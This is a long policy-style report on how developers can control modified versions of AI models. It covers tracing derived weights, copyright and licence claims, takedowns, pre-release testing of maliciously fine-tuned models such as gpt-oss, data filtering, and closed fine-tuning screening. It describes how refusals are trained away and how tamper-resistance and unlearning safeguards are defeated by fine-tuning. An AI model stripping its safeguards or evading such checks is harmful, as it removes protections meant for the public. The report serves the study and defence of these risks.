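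The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in unmodified models, but it becomes clear over enough examples. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. In the three models that came closest to evading detection, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. To let an outsider verify the result, however, Alder would have to disclose at least part of its training order, and many developers keep their training data secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only a portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

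The output tests by Nikolić and by Zhang assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade them. Distillation is also harder to prove than fine-tuning. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing* doubted that licence terms on distilled models would deter many people, because it would cost so much to prove that a small model came from a particular large one.

### Whether copyright protects weights

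Even if Alder can prove that Cedar's model was derived from Alder's, its legal position depends largely on whether it owns copyright in the weights. Alder has no contract with Cedar, so it normally cannot bring a contract claim against Cedar, but it could bring a copyright claim.

Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons for thinking that US law leaves weights unprotected. First, the US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. The Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training equally well. Second, US copyright does not extend to a procedure, process or method of operation, and weights are arguably one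 of these.

The best counterargument is that US courts give copyright protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads Alder's weights also copies the whole file, not just a functional feature of it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

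Alder would probably also struggle to claim that its weights are a protected compilation of its training data, because developers rarely own that data and collecting whatever is available on the web involves little creative selection. The argument could also be used against developers, since authors who sue AI companies argue that models contain their works. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can run the model with other software.

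*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also argues that weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works because they are functional, not expressive, but observes that companies have gained exclusive control over what their models learn anyway. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation likewise describes a file of weights as "basically data at that point". Because it is unclear which rights cover weights, OpenMDW grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so that users have permission whichever of these exist. This approach would not work for a developer that wants to restrict users, because naming a right in a licence does not create it.

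No US court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. Two European rulings of November 2025 addressed a related question, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. Both cases concern claims against a developer, so neither settles what a developer can claim against someone who copies its model.

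A Chinese ruling is closer to Alder's problem. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used unfair-competition law to protect the structure and parameters of a model behind a face-to-cartoon filter in the video app Douyin. The claim was against the company behind a rival app, B612. Such a claim does not require copyright, but it suits a dispute between competing businesses better than one with a hobbyist such as Cedar.

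### Claims against Birch and Cedar

Suppose Alder licenses its model to Birch on condition that Birch passes on the list of forbidden uses. Birch fine-tunes the model and publishes it without any terms. Cedar downloads Birch's version, knows nothing about Alder, and uses it for something on the list.

If copyright protects the weights, Alder can probably sue Birch for infringement, because Birch had permission to distribute the model only with the terms attached. The licence's wording matters because US law distinguishes conditions, which limit the copyright permission, from covenants, which are promises made alongside it. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A duty to enclose the licence with each copy is closely tied to copying and distribution, which copyright controls. A ban on using the model for fraud is less closely tied to them and could well be a covenant.

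Alder could also sue Cedar, which copied the weights by downloading and compressing them. Cedar's ignorance might reduce the damages but would not excuse the copying. If Alder's licence gives rights directly to every recipient, Cedar could argue that it had permission all along, but it would then have to show that it had met the licence's conditions, which it had never read. A US developer must normally apply to register its copyright before it sues, so the Copyright Office would probably consider the authorship question before a judge did.

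If copyright does not protect the weights, Alder has to rely on contract, and its claim against Birch depends on how Birch got the model. US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to accept by clicking a button, and generally refuse to enforce terms that are merely posted on a website. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a federal appeals court described an intermediate kind, in which a notice near the sign-in button mentions the terms but the user does not have to tick a box. Meta and Stability AI both require a click before people can download from their official pages, as Henderson and Lemley note, but many re-uploaded copies can be downloaded without one. If Birch used one of those copies, it may not have agreed to any terms.

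A valid contract can still be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most likely to be preempted. Safety terms are more likely to survive because they concern the harm done with a model rather than copying. US courts disagree about how broadly preemption applies to contracts, so the result could depend on where Alder sues.

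Even a successful contract claim might not achieve much. Alder would struggle to put a figure on its loss when Birch leaves out a list of forbidden uses. A court could order Birch to stop distributing the model, but the order would not recover Cedar's copy.

Alder would normally have no contract claim against Cedar. Courts have sometimes held later users to terms attached to a particular copy of a program, typically where the terms appear on screen when the user opens it. Birch removed the terms, so Cedar never saw them. A letter from Alder would not obviously change this, because Cedar already has the file and needs nothing more from Alder. Alder could accuse Cedar of helping Birch break its contract only if Cedar had known about the contract.

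| Situation | Alder's claim against Birch | Alder's claim against Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright protects the weights | Infringement, if passing on the terms was a condition; otherwise breach of contract | Infringement, unless Cedar holds a direct licence and has met its conditions |
| No copyright, and Birch accepted the terms | Breach of contract, unless preempted | Normally none |
| No copyright, and Birch never accepted the terms | Normally none | Normally none |

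Other US laws do not fill the gap. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected the argument that a person who trains away a model's refusals has circumvented a technical protection, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids in some circumstances. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes accessing computers or files without the right to do so, and Cedar already has the whole model. Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to call fine-tuning such a model hacking.

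### Termination and takedown notices

Alder can terminate Birch's licence without going to court. If copyright protects the weights, Birch infringes by continuing to copy or distribute the model after termination. If it doesn't, Birch may never have needed the licence. Birch may still have promised by contract to delete its files, but Alder cannot check whether it has. California's duty to revoke certain licences has the same weakness when the licensee holds the weights.

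Under the DMCA, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a host such as GitHub or Hugging Face, stating that a file infringes its rights. A host that removes the file promptly is protected from liability, so hosts tend to comply without examining the claim closely. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host may restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has sued.

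Meta released the original Llama only to approved researchers, but copies soon leaked. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests against unofficial repositories, but the model kept spreading, people began to contest the requests, and Meta eventually gave up. To continue against an uploader who contested a request, Meta would have had to sue and defend its copyright in the weights in court.

Takedowns work better for people whose copyright is not in doubt. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated labelled as MIT-licensed. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced its withdrawal in 2023, but models already trained on it remained in use.

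### Gated downloads and host rules

A gate is a step users must complete before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to log in, accept terms and share their username and email address. It can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This gives Alder a record that Birch accepted the licence, which would settle the first question in a contract claim. The publisher can refuse suspicious applicants, but it has little way to check what the others intend to do.

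The gate applies only to the page it is on. If Birch uploads its fine-tuned model without a gate, Cedar can download it anonymously. Alder could require Birch to gate its page too, but that would be another flow-down clause, which Cedar could break in turn.

Hosts can remove a model or close an account under their own rules, whether or not anyone owns copyright in the weights. Those rules bind Cedar as soon as it opens an account to upload something, even if it has never heard of Alder. The host is therefore the only party in the chain that has a direct agreement with every uploader on its site.

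Hosts have used this power against derivatives that broke no licence. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse, even though its base model, GPT-J, has an Apache 2.0 licence. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share modified image generators, banned models made to depict real people, whatever their base models' licences allowed. Civitai also lets uploaders specify whether others may share merges of their models, and whether those merges may have different permissions.

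These rules reflect the host's priorities, which may differ from the developer's. A host may act quickly on sexual images of real people but ignore a missing licence file.

### Enforcement so far

Public records show little enforcement against people who modify open-weight models. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse, and no such case has become widely known since. They found mostly account suspensions, which only work on hosted models, and Meta's abandoned takedown campaign. Nikolić and colleagues mention a report that a Llama model was used for military purposes in breach of its licence, but no lawsuit is known to have followed. Private settlements and warnings would not appear in these records.

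Developers have reasons not to sue over their terms of use. A developer that sued might lose and establish that such terms are unenforceable. Many developers also train on web pages whose owners forbid it, and Henderson and Lemley point out that these companies benefit when courts refuse to enforce such prohibitions. If one of them sued Birch for ignoring its terms, it would have to argue against its own interest in other cases.

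Public authorities face fewer of these difficulties. In August 2024 a civil lawsuit in the name of the people of California targeted the operators of websites that produced fake nude images of real people. According to the complaint, people had modified open-source image generators for this purpose. The case relies on California's law against unfair business practices, so the state does not have to prove who owns the weights or whether anyone accepted a licence.

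None of these remedies recovers copies that other people already hold. A court order against Cedar would cover Cedar's own copy and future uploads, but Alder would have to find everyone who had downloaded the model from Cedar and pursue each of them separately.

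## Assessing modified versions before weights are released

Licences and lawsuits will not stop someone who is willing to break the terms and hard to find. A developer that wants to keep such a person from making a dangerous derivative has to act before it publishes the weights. Some developers therefore make dangerous derivatives privately and test the capabilities of these versions before deciding whether to release the original model.

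### The most dangerous feasible version

In an ordinary safety test, the developer gives the finished model harmful requests and counts the refusals. This works fairly well for a closed model, because customers use the model that the developer tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker with the weights can change the model before using it. Refusals can also hide what a model knows. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, whether it knows nothing or a great deal. Filters supplied with the weights don't solve the problem, because the user can switch them off.

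The developer therefore needs to know how much harm the worst feasible version could help someone do. Let h(v) be a score for the harm that version v makes possible, and let V(M, B) be all the versions that someone could make from model M with a budget B of money, data and skill. The developer wants to estimate

H(M, B) = the largest h(v) among all v in V(M, B).

The budget has to have a limit, because someone with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch and would not need Alder's.

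A developer can't try every modified version, so it makes a few and takes the highest score, which is only a lower bound on H. If Alder's most dangerous version scores 40, a score of 40 is possible, but a more skilled attacker might reach 60.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already obtain. If a downloadable model from another developer reaches 39 after the same treatment, Alder's release adds one point. Absolute risk is the release's own level of risk, here at least 40. A release can have low marginal risk but high absolute risk when equally dangerous models are already available.

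Testing for the worst version also covers some cases where someone makes a model more dangerous by accident. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for legitimate science or security work can also give it a dangerous ability. A firm like Birch that specialised in virology could increase the risk without removing any of the model's refusals.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives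 novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

The framework also tracks AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they judged the model far from High in that area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

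For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what people might extract from a closed model by getting round its safeguards.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models or human experts |
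|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528, below human experts |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Similar to all three open models, above human experts |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above the open models |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
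| Professional-level hacking competitions | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks to break into | Both at zero without hints | No comparison |

Testing the released model can greatly understate what a modified version can do. On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the modified version exceeded the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The modified version scored higher partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was better at biology.

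Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. However, an attacker can try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could feasibly make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably be noticed.

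OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. OpenAI then released the model. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as one factor in that decision, and accept that the release may have slightly increased the biological capability that was openly available.

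The conclusion about marginal risk is fairly secure for the models of that time, because the main bias in the comparison exaggerates the risk gpt-oss adds. OpenAI gave only its own model the harmful training, so it compared the worst version of gpt-oss it could make with ordinary versions of rival models. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, narrowing the gap.

The conclusion about absolute risk is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they had limited training data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. Each of these could have made their scores too low. Using o3 as the reference point also leaves little room for error in biology, because the modified model roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests, and only a month earlier OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT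 Agent as High in that field.

### What developers' frameworks require

Several large developers publish frameworks that say which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. EU law requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The developers' frameworks differ considerably in how thoroughly they cover fine-tuning by other people.

Meta introduced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, published on 8 April 2026. The framework covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights or offering customers a fine-tuning service, it commits to training the model in the relevant domains to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. In these cases, Meta also assumes that an adversary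 can change the model's behaviour through further training. For closed releases without a fine-tuning service, it assumes the adversary can only send prompts.

In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that stays below 75% in every category counts as "moderate or lower" risk. One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally "high", and Meta will not release it in that form before running harder tests, such as having it try to break into a simulated corporate network without setting off alarms. For an open-weight release, Meta applies these thresholds to fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

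Meta's rules allow it to release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate. Refusals can help do this for a closed model. In Meta's biology example, a model would have to refuse or answer safely in at least 80% of cases on one test, and in at least 40% when people attack its safeguards with known techniques. But the adversary Meta assumes for open weights can train refusals away, so the rules leave little room for publishing the weights of a model that is safe only because it refuses.

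Meta also presumes that a minor modification keeps the risk rating of the underlying model, and it requires the modified version to have safeguards at least equivalent to those of the original. This presumption can work inside Meta, which controls both versions, but it would be a poor assumption about Birch's model because Meta's framework doesn't require Birch to keep any safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties the strength of testing to the access people will have to a model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model whose weights will be released. The gpt-oss study applied this approach four months later.

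In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recognises that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards, and its main response is to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. That protection is less relevant to the Gemma models, whose weights Google publishes. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2024 report on Gemma and Meta's report on Llama 3 as examples of developers estimating harm from how often the released model refuses.

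The Chinese developer DeepSeek warned in its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1 that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. Its published safety evaluation concentrated on harmful requests and on prompts designed to get round refusals. The warning falls well short of Meta's commitment to train and test a more dangerous version before release.

### The release of Muse Spark Open

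Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from an announcement what a developer tested. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It also says that the results demonstrate strong safeguards and that the model met the thresholds for release. It assessed the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which has a different name from the April document. Meta does not state in the announcement whether the thresholds applied only to the published model or also to versions it had fine-tuned for harm. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

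If the newer framework keeps the April commitments, Meta should have tested fine-tuned versions. The extra safety training cannot replace such a test, because anyone who downloads the improved model can train it further, and Meta encourages them to do so for their own purposes. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for two kinds of further training on the day of the release.

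Hardware limits who can do this, though less than the model's size suggests. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers. A fine-tuned version has the same number of weights, so it would run on them too. Training a model of this size takes far more equipment, but only one person has to do the training and upload the result.

PyTorch's title indicates that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta had already offered as a closed model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* documents the tests that supported the launch of the first version in Meta's own assistant. Those results aren't enough for an open release. The April framework requires Meta to update its report when a model moves from closed to open, because people can do more with an open model.

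Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A republished model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the smaller Muse Glimmer "moderate or lower" in all three risk areas but marks the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control as "inferred", which suggests less direct testing in those two areas. Inferring a weaker model's ratings from a larger model can be reasonable, but it is an even less direct measure of what a determined modifier could achieve.

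### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to make the worst feasible version less dangerous, for example by removing hazardous texts before training begins. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps (single updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning. According to the researchers, this was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. They saw no loss in the models' unrelated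 abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents may not need to fine-tune at all. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on particular pathogens and still have a useful general model, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

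OpenAI used a milder form of filtering for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous biological content and roughly halving several other biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology.

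The researchers conclude that halving the data brought no easy gain in safety, but that an attacker might also gain little by restoring it. The second conclusion is tentative, and elsewhere they list restoring the filtered documents as a way their study could have underestimated the risk. The result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half as many examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the examples altogether. *Deep Ignorance* also used much smaller models, and a larger model may be able to work out more of the missing material from ordinary science.

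### Training for resistance to tampering

The other approach tries to make the finished weights difficult to retrain. During training, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the imitation attack fails. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that keep

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

as low as possible. L_useful is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, and L_harm is that attacked model's error on harmful tasks, which the developer wants to keep high. The factor λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

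In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method for making safeguards resist tampering and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to how they fine-tuned the models could defeat the protection. They warn that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

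Che, Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods meant to erase knowledge from a trained model.

On these results, filtering is the sturdier of the two approaches, but it has been tested against much less further training than modifiers do for ordinary commercial or scientific reasons. The smaller Llemma model, for instance, is Code Llama, itself a further-trained version of Llama 2, trained on about 200 billion more tokens. That is more than 600 times the amount in the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker would have trouble finding that much text about biological weapons, so the gap matters more in fields where relevant text is plentiful.

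Resistance to fine-tuning can still be worthwhile if it makes safeguards harder to remove. A safeguard that takes a skilled team several weeks to remove will stop most hobbyists. But once one team succeeds, it can publish the altered weights for others to download, and the safeguard then offers much less protection. Fine-tuning that removes a safeguard also can't be distinguished in advance from fine-tuning that Alder wants to allow, so a model that resists all retraining would be of little use to Birch.

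### Later modifiers and irreversible releases

Testers assessing a model before release have to anticipate people who will work on it for years, with better tools, cheaper computing and other models to merge with it. Williams and colleagues nevertheless expect that regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks from modification, since those developers usually have the most resources. They also warn that this duty could lead developers to restrict harmless modifications.

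Developers can underestimate how much effort modifiers will put in. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not afford to build a comparable model, but Cursor put more computing power into Composer 2 than had gone into its base model. Cursor wanted a better coding assistant, but a state could spend as much on a harmful modification.

If a developer underestimates the risk of a closed model, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall published weights. Meta promises to update its reports after a major incident, which would help hosts and careful users but would not change copies already downloaded. Uncertainty in a test therefore ought to count for more when the release is open. A developer could allow for this uncertainty by requiring the modified model to score well below the danger threshold.

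Supporters of open release reply that absolute capability is the wrong measure, because withholding one model achieves little if people can download another that is just as dangerous. This is a strong argument for a single release, and it was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, but it is weaker for a series of releases. Suppose that a score of 60 marks a serious danger, and that four developers in turn release models whose most dangerous modified versions score 50, 54, 58 and 62. Each release after the first adds only four points to what was already available, but the last one exceeds 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

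A developer's choice of baseline can affect whether another company's risky release makes its own model look safer. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the company assesses whether an outcome would be possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Another company's risky release therefore does not make Meta's own model look safer, although Meta also tests comparable models for context.

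Open release also has benefits to weigh against these risks. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues for distributing advanced AI widely instead of concentrating it, so that individuals can use it for their own ends. This general argument for access does not show that a particular model's benefits exceed its dangers. The argument is more specific in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner repair them. Meta commits to studying, before it decides on a release, whether such a capability would help attackers or defenders more.

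Meta also lists the alternative of giving defenders access first, including large software suppliers and widely used open-source projects. They could then repair flaws before attackers had the same model. A small hospital or firm probably wouldn't qualify for this early access and might benefit more from weights it can run itself. The defensive case is harder to make in biology, because a laboratory can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software company can a patch.

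## Fine-tuning closed models under the provider's terms

A developer that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers, as Alder could have done for Birch, can reject the training data, test the resulting model, monitor its use and switch it off. It would have none of these controls over a stranger's copy if it had published the weights.

Stanford HAI warned in a 2024 policy brief on the study by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This is true of trained refusals, which a customer's data can weaken in both kinds of model, but less true of the provider's other controls, which keep working after fine-tuning changes the weights.

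OpenAI opened its self-service fine-tuning in August 2023, and says that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. That is too many to review by hand, so most of the checks on fine-tuning are automatic.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

As of December 2026, customers can fine-tune few of the leading closed models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published timeline, which gives no reason for the closure. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training on example answers, listed only models from the older GPT-4.1 family.

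Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. In September 2026 Google Cloud added to its web console a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a rule for scoring the model's answers. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Its November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon do not list fine-tuning among those models' features.

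Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its own API and tells interested customers to ask their contact at the company. Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model that customers could tune on a public service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered the tuning on its model-hosting service, Bedrock, from November 2024 (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). It was available only in AWS's Oregon region, where AWS stopped accepting new tuning jobs in March 2026 and retired the model in September.

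A customer has to check the retirement schedule as well as the list of supported models. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku, three months after AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it.

| Model | Service | Who can start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Existing customers who have kept using a tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
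| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud | Customers generally, since 20 November 2026 |
| Current Claude models | Anthropic | Nobody through the public API; customers may ask about a private arrangement |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | Nobody, since 10 March 2026 |
| Nova 2 Lite, Amazon's own model | Amazon Bedrock | Customers generally, as of August 2026 |

A closed provider can therefore stop new derivatives of a model at any time, whereas an open-weight developer has to decide before release whether to allow them. The provider can also choose its customers, but if its fine-tuning service is automated, it has little evidence of their intentions beyond the data they submit and how they later use the model.

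### Screening, training and testing

Birch's fine-tuning job would begin with a file of example prompts and the answers Birch wants. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The provider receives the whole file, so it can examine the training data before fine-tuning starts. An open-weight developer normally sees a derivative's training data only if the modifier publishes it.

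Microsoft, which has run its own service for fine-tuning OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, described the screening in documentation from March 2025. If the system finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer is not charged and receives a list of the categories involved, such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI also rejects files. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported a rejection even though the company's public moderation tool had flagged none of the file's examples.

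According to the rejection message, some examples violated OpenAI's usage policies, but it did not identify which ones. A provider has some reason to keep its exact test private, since publishing it would help people write files that pass. But honest customers then have to guess which examples to remove.

Researchers have shown that screening the training data does not catch every harmful fine-tuning job. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that providers now combine screening with tests of the finished model and moderation of requests and answers during use. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a scoring rule instead of example answers, so the provider has to examine that rule as well as the prompts.

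The provider then runs the training on its own machines. Google Cloud describes the result as a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original one. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, and lets customers further fine-tune a model they have already tuned. The provider therefore has a complete record of how each derivative was made, including its parent, its data and its intermediate versions, so Alder would not need the statistical tests used to trace open-weight models.

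After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and if the model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category it failed, so that the customer can change the data and try again. Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes a similar test between training and deployment.

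This compulsory test addresses the accidental loss of refusals, which most open-weight licences do not cover. Because the test is compulsory, Birch would not have to suspect a problem or know how to look for one. The test measures only how often a model gives unacceptable answers, whereas OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured how capable a model could become. None of the test's 13 categories is specifically for biology or hacking, though the one for illegal acts overlaps with these subjects. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations for their intended use.

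Automatic tests can also block harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer described training a version of GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. A model retrained on an older dataset with the same settings also failed, although an earlier model trained on that dataset had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. A provider can correct such an error for all customers at once, but until it does, the customer has no other way to deploy the model.

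Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation, a preview feature that runs when training ends. It can help Birch compare versions of its model, but it does not replace a compulsory safety test, because a careless customer can leave the evaluation out.

### Monitoring people who use the tuned model

Once Birch's model is running, every request to it passes through the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models as well as its own. Customers can label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one of their users. OpenAI may block an identifier linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and an organisation can lose all access if its users repeatedly violate OpenAI's policies.

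Google made a similar label generally available on 11 November 2026. It is meant for resellers and apps that serve many separate users. If Dogwood's housing app runs on Birch's account and one tenant uses it for fraud, the label lets Google act against that tenant without suspending everyone. The provider still relies on its customer to assign the codes properly. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, because OpenAI would see only the new code.

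The contract permits this monitoring. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars the company from using customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services without their consent, but lets it use them to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the agreement, and must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, though it can act without notice where necessary.

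Suspension works here, unlike the termination of an open-weight licence, because the customer has no copy to fall back on.

### Who owns a tuned model and what they may do with it

Under the same agreement, the customer keeps its rights in the data it uploads and owns the model's outputs. It gets a limited right to use OpenAI's services but no intellectual property rights in them. The agreement does not separately assign ownership of tuned models. On the most natural reading, Birch would own its letters and the letters the model writes, while OpenAI would keep the weights, including those changed by training on Birch's data. The clause is unchanged in the version of the terms dated 1 January 2026, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas.

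Birch could not take the model elsewhere. According to OpenAI's guide, customers call a tuned model by its identifier through the API, and OpenAI's agreement forbids attempts to extract a model or discover its components. Google runs tuned Gemini models on its own endpoints. AWS described a tuned Claude 3 Haiku as a separate copy that only the customer could use, but the customer did not receive the weights.

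OpenAI's usage policies apply to a tuned model as they do to the original, because both are part of its services. The agreement also makes the customer responsible for everyone who uses the model through its application. Birch could build an app for Dogwood's tenants, but it would have to prevent them from breaking OpenAI's policies, and it could not resell or lease its account to Cedar. Birch's responsibility for the tenants resembles a flow-down clause, except that OpenAI can cut off both Birch and the tenants if Birch neglects it.

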